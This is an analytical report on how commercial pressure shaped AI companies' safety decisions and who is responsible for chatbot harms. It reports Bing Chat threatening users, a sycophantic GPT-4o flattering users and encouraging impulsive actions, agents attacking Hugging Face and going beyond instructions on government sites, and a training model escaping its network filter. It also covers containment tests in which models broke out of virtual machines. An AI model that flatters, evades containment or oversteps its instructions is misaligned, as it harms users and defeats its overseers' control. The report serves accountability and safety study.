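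Bloomberg later reported that one employee who tried Bard before its launch had called it "a pathological liar", and that another had asked Google not to release it. The manager in charge of the review overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. She told the Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the review and added risks the reviewers had missed. Google described Bard as an experiment and limited access at first.

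These precautions are a reasonable defence of how Google released Bard, but they don't explain the timing. Competition had changed a great deal in three months, with little change in the technology. Bard meets all three conditions and is good evidence that commercial pressure brought a release forward. The haste didn't serve Google well. An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error about a space telescope, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value in a day.

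Microsoft had an unusually clear reason to release Bing Chat quickly, having told investors that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion a year in revenue. Soon after the launch, the chatbot produced threats against one user and messages urging a journalist to leave his wife. Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited conversations to five questions each. It said that long conversations confused the model and that it hadn't expected people to use a search tool this way.

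That explanation is less convincing because people testing the chatbot in India had complained of hostile replies in November 2022. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft against moving too fast. In 2024, after first denying it, Microsoft confirmed to the Times that part of the Indian test had used an early version of GPT-4 without prior approval from a safety board it ran with OpenAI. Microsoft may have skipped the board by mistake rather than to save time, but the warnings and the missed approval together make commercial influence likely.

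### The compute pledge and the resignations of 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get compute. Fortune then reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests.

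The promise required less compute than it sounds. OpenAI's finance chief has put the company's compute at about 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. If the compute it had secured by mid-2023 was close to the first figure, a fifth of it would be 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of what OpenAI had in 2025. OpenAI could have kept the promise and still used nearly all its new chips for other purposes.

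OpenAI dissolved the team in the first year of the four-year pledge, though it may originally have planned to provide most of the compute towards the end. This is the strongest case against the company because it had made a specific public promise and its products needed the same scarce compute. However, much of the evidence comes from people who left unhappy or spoke anonymously, and OpenAI has not published figures on what the team received.

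The launch of GPT-4o in the same month is a less clear case. OpenAI presented the model one day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported that staff had squeezed the tests for catastrophic dangers into a week, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew the results. "We basically failed at the process," one person told the paper. OpenAI replied that it hadn't cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. The launch date evidently determined how long the testers had, but there is no comparable evidence that it changed the result of a test.

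### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best documented case, because the company published a long account of its own mistake. The update made ChatGPT sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), ChatGPT also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

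The problem arose in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, each of which had looked beneficial, together weakened the main signal that had limited flattery.

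A small change in the weight given to user ratings can have this effect. Suppose a user shares a bad business plan. The main signal scores an honest reply 8 and a flattering reply 6, while users rate them 4 and 9. If user ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest reply scores higher, 7.2 to 6.6. If they count for 30%, the flattering reply scores higher, 6.9 to 6.8, and training begins to favour flattery.

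Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no test for it in the release process. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI released the update because users had liked it, and now says this was "the wrong call".

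OpenAI completed the release of the GPT‑4o update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the update.

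OpenAI's account offers only moderate support for the view that commercial pressure influenced the decision. In that account, managers had to weigh favourable numbers against a vague impression, and reasonable people might have trusted the numbers. But The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the version OpenAI released had won its trial partly because users were more likely to return to it daily, and that staff had specifically discussed the sycophancy before the launch. If that is right, the experts' advice was clearer than OpenAI's account suggests, and managers gave more weight to a number that was close to a measure of sales.

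Commercial pressure therefore probably had an influence, but this could have happened without anyone choosing money over safety. OpenAI trained and judged the model partly by what pleased customers, and managers could have sincerely believed that a more pleasing model was a better one. OpenAI withdrew the update quickly, which counts in its favour, although users were already mocking the update publicly. The company has since promised to treat problems such as deception and unhealthy personality traits as reasons to block a launch, even when user trials go well.

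### Gemini 2.5 Pro and its missing report

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, and made it available to free users within days. It did not publish a safety report until April 16, and critics said this first version lacked detail. Google had promised the US government in 2023 that it would publish reports on significant new models, and it made further promises of openness at a summit in Seoul in 2024. Sixty British parliamentarians later signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its promises.

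Google answered that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish documentation when the model left the experimental stage. Companies normally test products on willing users before general release, but anyone could use this model, so the experimental label reduced what Google had to publish and did little to limit how many people were exposed.

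Google had a commercial reason to release a leading model quickly, and it broke at least the spirit of its promises. Writing a report takes time, but Google could have written it before the launch. Commercial pressure therefore probably delayed the report. No public evidence shows that Google skipped or shortened the tests, which would be much more serious.

Google's practice has since improved. When it released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it published a description of the model and a separate report on the dangerous abilities covered by its safety framework. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. The law exempts models that a developer shares mainly to develop or evaluate them, so a company could still benefit from calling a release experimental.

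### Rules that loosen when rivals take risks

Some safety frameworks include rules for responding to competitors. In April 2025, OpenAI added a clause under which it "may adjust" its safety requirements if a rival releases a "high-risk system without comparable safeguards", as *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) reports. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

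Google's 2025 framework is vaguer, and whether Google adopts some of its protocols may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones. Anthropic can also base an argument on rivals' models if its board and its trust approve.

The argument for such clauses is that a safeguard prevents little harm if criminals can easily get the same help elsewhere. Suppose a filter turns away 10 dangerous users and 1,000 harmless ones each day. If all 10 can use a rival's unprotected model instead, the filter inconveniences the 1,000 but prevents almost no harm. A public clause with conditions is also better than a strict rule that a company quietly breaks.

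The first objection is that the company has a conflict of interest in judging whether the conditions hold. The second is that if several companies have such clauses, they can keep lowering their safeguards in response to one another. Suppose three developers' safeguards block 99%, 95% and 80% of dangerous requests. The first could drop to 96% and the second to 81%, and each would still block more than the developer below it. The first could then drop to 82% and still block more than the second. OpenAI's condition on overall risk should prevent this, but only if someone adds up the effect of all the changes.

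A second weak model can also add to the harm, because a criminal whom the first misleads or refuses may succeed with the second.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, criticises OpenAI for changes that include downgrading or dropping some risks it used to track. He acknowledges that other laboratories do some of the same things, but adds that "Reality does not grade on a curve." The defence that rivals do the same is weakest for dangers that depend on the total risk the world faces.

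These clauses name rivals' conduct as a reason to relax safety rules, which is evidence that competition has influenced the rules. They are not evidence that a company has used them to release a dangerous model. OpenAI would have to announce that it was relaxing its rules, which gives outsiders some chance of catching the change.

Anthropic has gone further by changing a rule. Time reported in February 2026 that the company had dropped a promise not to train a model unless it could guarantee beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said such promises made little sense for one company while competitors were rushing ahead. His statement is direct evidence of competitive influence, although Anthropic maintains that its commitment to developing AI safely hasn't changed, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

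Companies now have less freedom to ignore the safety frameworks they publish. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its published framework and to give reasons for any material change, though it doesn't stop the developer from writing a looser one. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers the models that fall under SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

### Advertising in ChatGPT

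In 2024 Sam Altman called advertising a "last resort" for OpenAI. The company began testing it in ChatGPT in February 2026, for American adults who use the free version or the cheapest subscription. Under OpenAI's stated rules, advertisements don't influence answers, they are labelled and separate from the answers, and advertisers don't see conversations. OpenAI also excludes users it believes to be under 18 and keeps advertisements away from sensitive topics such as mental health and politics.

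The main worry is that advertising gives companies a financial reason to keep users engaged for longer. For example, if an answer costs one cent to produce and brings in an average of 1.5 cents from advertising, the company makes a net 20 cents when a free user stays for 40 more answers. Without advertising, it would lose 40 cents. OpenAI has said that it doesn't optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, which is the right rule for this problem if the company follows it.

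The rule still allows other targets, however. The New York Times reported that in October 2025, before the advertisements began, the head of ChatGPT set a goal of raising the number of daily users by 5% by the end of the year. A company can pursue that goal without trying to lengthen conversations. A more agreeable chatbot might help, as the April update did in trials. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI when the advertisements began, warned that the company would face growing pressure to override its own rules.

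Little public evidence exists on whether advertising has changed how ChatGPT behaves. Outsiders can send the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements and compare the answers. This would reveal a bias towards advertisers, but not a change that OpenAI made for everyone. Researchers would need OpenAI's records of what it rewarded in training and why it chose one version over another to detect such a change.

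OpenAI introduced advertising to make money, and this gave it a new incentive. No known safety decision departed from a rule or from expert advice because of advertising, and nobody has shown that advertising made ChatGPT less safe.

### OpenAI's training pauses in 2026

The best evidence on the other side comes from 2026, when OpenAI twice stopped part of its most valuable work.

| | August | September–October |
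|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face; a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability | A research model got around its internet restrictions |
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | September 20 to October 1 |
| Cost, in OpenAI's words | "great cost and delays", mainly from new security work | "a real competitive cost" |

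OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced the first pause on August 18. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold after the two weeks. OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference it checks. If the monitored work costs $100 million, monitoring adds about $20 million.

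OpenAI hasn't published the cost of either pause, but earlier figures give a rough upper limit. If half of the $50 billion it committed to compute for 2026 goes to research and training, as in 2025, two weeks of that work costs about $1 billion. The August pause covered only part of that work, and OpenAI could use some of the idle chips for other tasks, so the direct cost was probably much lower. Losing time to rivals may have mattered more, but its cost is harder to estimate.

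OpenAI also had reasons besides conscience to pause. Its *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during development for any model that reached the "Critical" level, regardless of release plans. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach that level for hacking. The company had also just harmed an outside business, and a second attack could have brought lawsuits and new laws.

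Those reasons make the pause less altruistic, but it still counts as evidence that commercial pressure didn't determine the outcome, at least after a public accident. The company was under heavy financial pressure, yet it followed an expensive rule that it could have weakened or interpreted narrowly.

The second pause followed a smaller incident. A model in training was supposed to use a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network filter and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model ran for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

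A month earlier, OpenAI had adopted a rule that staff should pause an activity if they couldn't rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the rule as immediate. The September response appears to break the rule, but a broken shutdown system is a good technical explanation, and nobody has produced evidence that staff kept the model running to save time. It is therefore unproven that commercial pressure contributed to the delay, though haste could have left the shutdown system poorly tested.

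OpenAI stopped the affected run before it decided on the wider pause. Condon (2026) reported that decision on September 26 in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*. The decision came hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents, in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites. The wider pause may therefore have lasted closer to one week than two. OpenAI also decided to start a new run rather than resume training the model involved, which meant giving up work it had already paid for.

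The US government wasn't forcing OpenAI to stop. President Trump said the country would not be "putting on brakes", although some lawmakers wanted a slowdown. Public embarrassment is a more likely outside influence. The September pause is the clearest case here of a company accepting a commercial loss for safety, partly because the escape seems to have done little damage.

### Safety cases after the pauses

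After the second pause began, OpenAI set out guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that an activity is safe enough to go ahead. The aviation and nuclear power industries use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring this kind of documentation before any further frontier reinforcement learning run, but calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

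The September incident illustrates their main weakness, which is that a written argument is unreliable if its assumptions are wrong. OpenAI already had a safety case for that training run, but it assumed that the model couldn't reach the live internet, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). But writing the assumption down also made it easy to see what had failed, and OpenAI stopped other work that relied on it.

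OpenAI then had its strongest models attack its own containment. *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Frontier training now runs without live internet access. A central system can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and a model must pass one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

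These measures cost money and mostly protect people who aren't OpenAI's customers, so they count against the claim that commercial pressure always overrides safety. But OpenAI introduced them after the accidents, and a sceptic could reasonably ask why a company with its resources hadn't tested its containment this way before July.

### Slowing down alone or together

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of AI companies asked the US government to help pace AI development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any laboratory from slowing down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This testimony is unusually direct because it comes from people who make or see the decisions, but their employers can also use it to explain why they haven't slowed down.

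OpenAI's pauses qualify the claim. It paused twice when no other company did, and investors still valued it at more than a trillion dollars. A company can evidently pause for a week or two without losing investors' support. A six-month pause would be a much harder test, and no company has tried one.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reports that Altman thinks shifting focus to safety would require sacrifices but be worth it. In November, he and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities, so that careful companies don't fall behind. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* also defends commercial competition as a source of progress and choice. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that the proposal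 doesn't set the first limit or name anyone to check it. Without those details, supporting the proposal commits OpenAI to very little.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* describes this as an odd statement from the head of research at "the company shipping fastest". If OpenAI is still developing models at full speed a year from now without better safeguards, it will have gone against its chief scientist's published advice.

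### Releases that companies held back

Companies have also limited or postponed releases. In July 2025 OpenAI delayed a model whose weights it planned to publish, saying it needed more safety tests before such an irreversible step. It released the model in August. Safety is a good explanation for the delay, but OpenAI might also have wanted time to improve its model, since a strong Chinese open-weight model had appeared on the day OpenAI announced the delay.

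Axios reported that by August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both offering some models to selected partners first and slowing some releases, though "neither is stopping". A limited release gives defenders time to repair flaws before attackers can use the model to find them. It also suits a company short of chips, which can serve its best customers first and charge them more. Limited releases are still modest evidence of restraint, because the companies give up some sales.

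### Research output and safety ratings

Single cases can't show how common these choices are. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identifies 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, about 12% of the 9,439 generative AI papers it covers, which were published between January 2020 and March 2025. It then compares the work of five companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, with that of six American universities.

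Researchers found that large AI developers increasingly concentrated their research on alignment and testing before release, while their attention to problems after release, such as bias, declined. They also found large gaps in research on health care, finance, misinformation, and persuasive or addictive features.

Commercial pressure could produce this pattern, but the data don't establish that it did. Alignment research also makes a model more useful, while a paper on how a company's own product misleads patients could help someone sue the company. However, published papers are a poor measure of research effort. A company may study addictive features and keep the results private, which would be a failure of openness rather than of research. It is also unclear from the data whether the pattern reflects companies' fear of lawsuits or researchers' preference for technical problems.

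Ratings of the companies are also mixed. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on AI, asked independent experts to grade eight developers, not including Microsoft. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. None of the eight scored above a D on plans for keeping control of AI more capable than people.

If financial pressure were the main influence on safety, Google should do better than OpenAI, because it can pay for caution out of its profits. Yet the index grades Google lower. The difference is small, and the index rewards companies for publishing what they do, so Google may be safer than its grade suggests. Still, the ranking is a reason to doubt that a company's finances determine how carefully it behaves.

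*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the written rules of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from other high-risk industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 52%, so much of the shortfall isn't due to unsolved science. Most frameworks don't specify which abilities should stop development. Most also set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so no one can show that a company has exceeded its limit.

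### What outsiders don't see

Outsiders are much more likely to learn about a safety decision if the company gave in to commercial pressure. Suppose a company makes 200 safety decisions in a year and gives in to commercial pressure in 20 of them. Angry staff reveal 10 of those, but only 9 of the other 180 become public, because a launch that goes as planned isn't news. The public then sees 19 decisions and concludes that the company gives in more than half the time, when the true figure is 10%.

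The public record can also understate the effect of commercial pressure. If the company announces 60 of its cautious decisions and only two of the decisions that gave way to pressure leak, pressure will appear to have changed about 3% of them. OpenAI chose to publish an account of its sycophancy mistake and to announce its pauses, while Google and Microsoft have published less of this kind. The larger number of cases about OpenAI is therefore weak evidence that it behaves worse.

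Developers can take months to disclose even serious incidents. An OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website in June 2026, and the authorities heard of it only in September. TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks* describes another late disclosure. OpenAI said that neither it nor the wider field had a clear standard for reporting such behaviour. The company also had an obvious commercial reason to wait, and without a standard to judge the delay against, nobody can tell whether that reason mattered more than the lack of a standard.

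Commercial pressure can change safety decisions in ways that even a company's complete records would not show. For example, an engineer who knows that the launch is in three weeks may never propose a test that takes eight, so the company breaks no rule and overrules no expert.

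## Responsibility for harm

A language model can harm someone even if nobody at the company that made it broke a rule. Whether the company is responsible then depends on what kind of responsibility is meant. A company is causally responsible if the harm would not have happened without something it did. It is morally responsible if it deserves blame, which usually requires that its people knew or should have known about the danger and could have acted differently. It is legally responsible, or liable, if a court can order it to pay or to change what it does.

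A company can be causally, legally or morally responsible for harm, and it can have one kind of responsibility without another. A pharmacist who labels a bottle correctly is part of the cause when a customer misreads the label, but is not to blame. A manufacturer may have to pay for harm caused by a faulty kettle even if no reasonable inspection would have caught the fault. A company that keeps quiet about a danger can deserve blame even where no law requires it to disclose the danger.

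A company can have a duty to prevent future harm even before anyone has settled whether it is to blame for past harm. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) describes a case in which a woman alleged that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her and that the chatbot had fuelled his delusions. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account locked for about three weeks, until a fuller hearing. The judge did not first have to decide whether OpenAI had done anything wrong. OpenAI was in a position to keep the account locked because it controlled it.

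### The problem of many hands

When many people contribute to a harm, each can blame someone else. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980, writing about government officials. With language models, those people often work for different companies. The model provider can say it didn't choose how its customer used the model. The cloud company can say it only sold access, and the downstream firm can say it relied on the experts who built the model. All three can say the user should have checked the answer.

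Tsoy justifies exempting the provider from liability by arguing that it doesn't fully control how downstream firms train and deploy its model. This is a reasonable simplification for an economist but a weak moral defence, because a provider with partial control can still be to blame for the part it controls.

The problem is also less serious than it can seem, because blame isn't a fixed quantity to be divided among the people responsible. Two people who together push a car off a cliff don't each deserve only half the blame that one person would. Compensation does have to be divided, because the owner lost one car and someone must decide how much each person pays.

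### Dangerous advice in a clinic's app

A hypothetical clinic buys access to an OpenAI model through Microsoft's cloud and builds the model into an app for patients. A woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the app whether she can use ibuprofen for a sore back, and the app tells her it is safe. The combination can cause serious bleeding, and she ends up in hospital with losses of $400,000.

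Suppose OpenAI's tests had shown that the model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 200 questions about drugs, and a clinic using the model knew that its patients ask 3,000 such questions a month. If nobody had both numbers, nobody would have known to expect 15 dangerous answers a month.

The clinic could have sent every question about drugs to a nurse for $2,000 a month, or OpenAI could have spent $5 million on training that made harmful answers much rarer. The nurse is far cheaper for one clinic. But if 1,000 clinics use the model, their nurses would cost $24 million a year in total, and the training becomes the better first step.

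The clinic pays Microsoft $300 a month and saves $5,000 in staff time. Microsoft no longer shares its revenue with OpenAI, so OpenAI may earn nothing directly from this sale.

| | What they knew | Could they have prevented it? | What they gained | Could they pay $400,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The model's error rate | Yes, for all clinics at once | Perhaps nothing directly | Yes, while investors fund it |
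| Microsoft | That a clinic was buying access | Partly, by requiring medical customers to test | $300 a month, less its costs | Easily |
| The clinic | How often patients ask about drugs | Yes, with a nurse | $5,000 a month, less the $300 | Probably only if its insurance covers AI |
| The patient | Which drugs she took | Yes, but she had little reason to doubt the answer | A quick answer | She bears the loss if nobody else does |

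The four tests give fairly consistent results for the patient, who knew little about the danger, gained little and can't afford the loss. Their results for the companies conflict. Microsoft can pay most easily and made money on the sale, but had the least influence on the answer. The clinic gained most from this app and could have prevented the injury, but may be unable to pay. OpenAI understood the model best and could have protected the most patients, but may have made no money from this patient.

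Blame depends mostly on who knew about the risk and who could have prevented the harm. If OpenAI had told its customers about the error rate, most of the blame would fall on the clinic, which could have paid for the nurse and still been $2,700 a month better off. If OpenAI had withheld the rate, the clinic's mistake would be much easier to forgive. Who should compensate the patient depends more on who gained and who is able to pay, especially if everyone took reasonable care.

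Real patients and families have made similar complaints about ChatGPT, which the patients used directly rather than through a clinic. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of Bowen Wan, a woman with epilepsy, sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed the schedule she followed to stop taking her anti-seizure drug. EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* adds that no court has tested their claim that this contributed to her death. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a pastor's allegation that ChatGPT's advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lung. Because these cases involve only one company and one user, the problem of many hands mostly disappears, but the dispute over what the user should have known remains.

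### Whether those who gain most should answer for harm

Many critics think that the large developers should answer for the harm their models do because they profit from them and understand them best. The argument has four premises:

1. When a product injures someone, the victim bears the cost unless somebody else does.
2. Those who profit from a risky activity should not leave its costs to people who did not share the profit.
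3. Those who can prevent a harm at reasonable cost have a duty to do so, and the duty is strongest for whoever can do it best.
4. Large developers gain most from language models and can best prevent the harm.

The conclusion is that large developers should answer for the harm first, even if others share the responsibility.

The first premise is hard to deny. The second needs a limit, because profiting from an activity is different from profiting from its misuse. An electricity company earns a few cents when a burglar switches on a lamp, but few people would say it should compensate the homeowner. The second premise is more convincing when the danger comes from the product itself and the seller earns more by accepting that danger, as when a company saves money by testing less.

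The third premise is the strongest. We expect more of a lifeguard than of other swimmers because a lifeguard can do more, regardless of what either earns. The premise also explains why a company that could have run the test can't escape the duty by remaining ignorant.

The fourth premise is a factual claim, and it overstates how similar the developers are. Google makes its models, sells them through its own cloud and puts them in its own products, so the company that gains from the models is mostly the one that controls them. OpenAI controls its models but loses money, while Microsoft receives about as much from OpenAI as OpenAI receives from its customers. The argument therefore supports the view that OpenAI has a strong duty to prevent harm and that Microsoft should help pay for it. It doesn't support blaming Microsoft for an error that only OpenAI could have found.

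### Misuse, open-ended tools and small firms

Developers object that they shouldn't be held responsible for what users do deliberately. OpenAI makes this defence in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports the widow's argument that the constitutional right to free speech doesn't protect the company.

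A chatbot company can learn more about its customers' plans than a shop that sells knives, because customers type those plans into its product. But dangerous users are hard to find. Suppose 50 of a chatbot's 500 million users are planning an attack, and a filter detects 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1 in 10,000 of the others. The filter then flags about 50,000 people, of whom 45 are planning an attack. The company can review the worst conversations, but reporting everyone on the list to the police would do a great deal of harm. The objection to holding the company responsible is therefore fair when a user gave few signs of danger, but much weaker once staff have reviewed the account and seen what the user intends.

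Developers can also predict some misuse and design for it. Carmakers fit seat belts and airbags even though bad driving causes most crashes. Similarly, a developer that knows distressed teenagers use its chatbot should design it with them in mind.

A related objection is that a language model is an open-ended tool, so nobody can test every question people might ask it, and that we don't hold a paper manufacturer responsible for what people write. The reply is that developers can foresee common uses without foreseeing every use. Questions about medicines are common, and a developer that promotes its model for health care encourages them. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 barred tailored medical advice without the involvement of a licensed professional. Such a rule helps if the company enforces it, but if the company knowingly sells to clinics that ignore it, the rule mainly shifts formal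 blame to the clinics.

Holding either the developer or a small downstream firm fully liable causes problems. If the clinic has to pay for every bad answer, it may go bankrupt over a fault it had no means of finding. If OpenAI always pays, the clinic has less reason to hire the nurse. The usual legal solution is to let the patient claim the full amount from either company and let the companies divide the bill. A clinic that had switched off a warning would then owe much of the bill. This protects the patient, but OpenAI might charge small clinics more or refuse to serve them, and some of their patients have no other quick way to get advice.

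### If a worse company would take its place

People who work at AI companies often defend their work by arguing that if a responsible company held back, a less responsible one would take its place. Whether this claim is true is a separate question from whether it would excuse the company if it were.

A careful company can defend staying in business by arguing that its customers would otherwise move to a worse company and more people would be harmed. Whether this is true depends on how many would move. Suppose a careful company has 100 million users and its chatbot seriously injures 10 people per million users each year, or 1,000 in all. A careless rival's chatbot injures 20 per million. If the careful company closes and 60% of its users switch to the rival, injuries rise to 1,200. If 40% switch and the rest stop using chatbots, injuries fall to 800. In this example, the defence is true only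 if more than half of the users switch.

But restraint rarely means leaving the market. Suppose the careful company adds a stricter filter that cuts its injury rate from 10 to 6 per million users, and 10 million of its 100 million users leave in annoyance for the rival. Total injuries fall from 1,000 to 740, with 540 at the careful company and 200 among those who left. The company would have to lose about 29 million users before the filter led to more injuries than it prevented. The defence that users would move to a more harmful rival can therefore justify staying in the market without justifying the rejection of almost any smaller precaution, though companies tend to use it for both.

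The Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind nearly the same grades, so it is also hard to tell which company is worst.

Suppose the claim is true anyway. The philosopher Bernard Williams described a similar choice in 1973. An older colleague offers George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical weapons, a job researching them. If George refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more zealously. If only the total amount of harm matters, George should accept. Williams thought it also matters that George himself would be doing work he believes is wrong, which this reasoning leaves out.

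Williams's point has less force for a company, which has no conscience to violate, though its staff do. Reducing harm can be a good reason to take part in a dangerous industry, just as it can be a good reason to take over a badly run orphanage. But we would expect the new director to run the orphanage better, and a child who went hungry there would still have a legitimate complaint even if the last director was worse.

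The replacement defence holds that if OpenAI didn't build its models, a rival would build others that might do more harm. This may justify OpenAI in building them, but it doesn't justify careless testing or reduce what the company owes to people its models injure. If a model injures a clinic's patient, OpenAI owes that patient no less because a rival's model might have injured two.

A company that believes the defence also has reason to support strict liability rules for everyone, since they would make carelessness expensive for the worse company too. OpenAI's support for the Illinois bill to limit liability for catastrophes is hard to reconcile with this reasoning. If lawsuits would ruin careful and careless companies alike, as a defender could argue, the remedy would be a better standard of care rather than protection for both.

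### Lawsuits over harm to ChatGPT users

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death by suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him and discouraged him from seeking help. OpenAI denied responsibility that November. It blamed Adam's death on his misuse of ChatGPT in breach of its terms, and said the chatbot had directed him more than 100 times to seek help.

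In February 2026 a judge grouped the Raines' case with 11 others for joint management (Superior Court of California, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Lawyers for some of the plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released an unreasonably dangerous product without adequate testing or warnings. They say the product's memory of intimate details, humanlike manner and excessive agreement fostered a harmful dependency. The order settled only how the cases would proceed, and paused them until a judge took charge of them.

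*OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (Swift, 2026) reports that there were about two dozen suits by July and that the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more. Microsoft is also a defendant in the coordinated litigation. In August the judge approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (MLex, 2026). There is no reported finding that OpenAI or Microsoft is liable, and the litigation could take years.

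A separate federal case concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that the judge refused to pause the case while the state cases continue. The decision concerned the overlap between the federal and state cases and did not address whether ChatGPT contributed to the deaths.

*Misguided Values of AI Companies and the Consequences for Patients* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times, calls the psychological harm from chatbots "foreseeable and preventable". OpenAI could have foreseen that some of its several hundred million users would be in crisis, and its flattering GPT-4o update made the danger more obvious. This supports a general duty to design for such users. A court must still decide whether the design contributed to a particular death, which is difficult because people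 in crisis usually have several troubles at once.

### How the claims against Character.AI and Google ended

Character.AI is a start-up whose chatbots play characters. Megan Garcia sued it in October 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. She also sued Google and the start-up's two founders, who had worked at Google and later returned.

In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let all but one of Garcia's claims proceed and accepted that Google could be liable as the maker of a component. Garcia alleged that the underlying model began at Google and that Google had a substantial role in integrating its models into the app, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. Google objected that she had identified no Google component in the product, according to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*. Google told Law360 that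 it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*).

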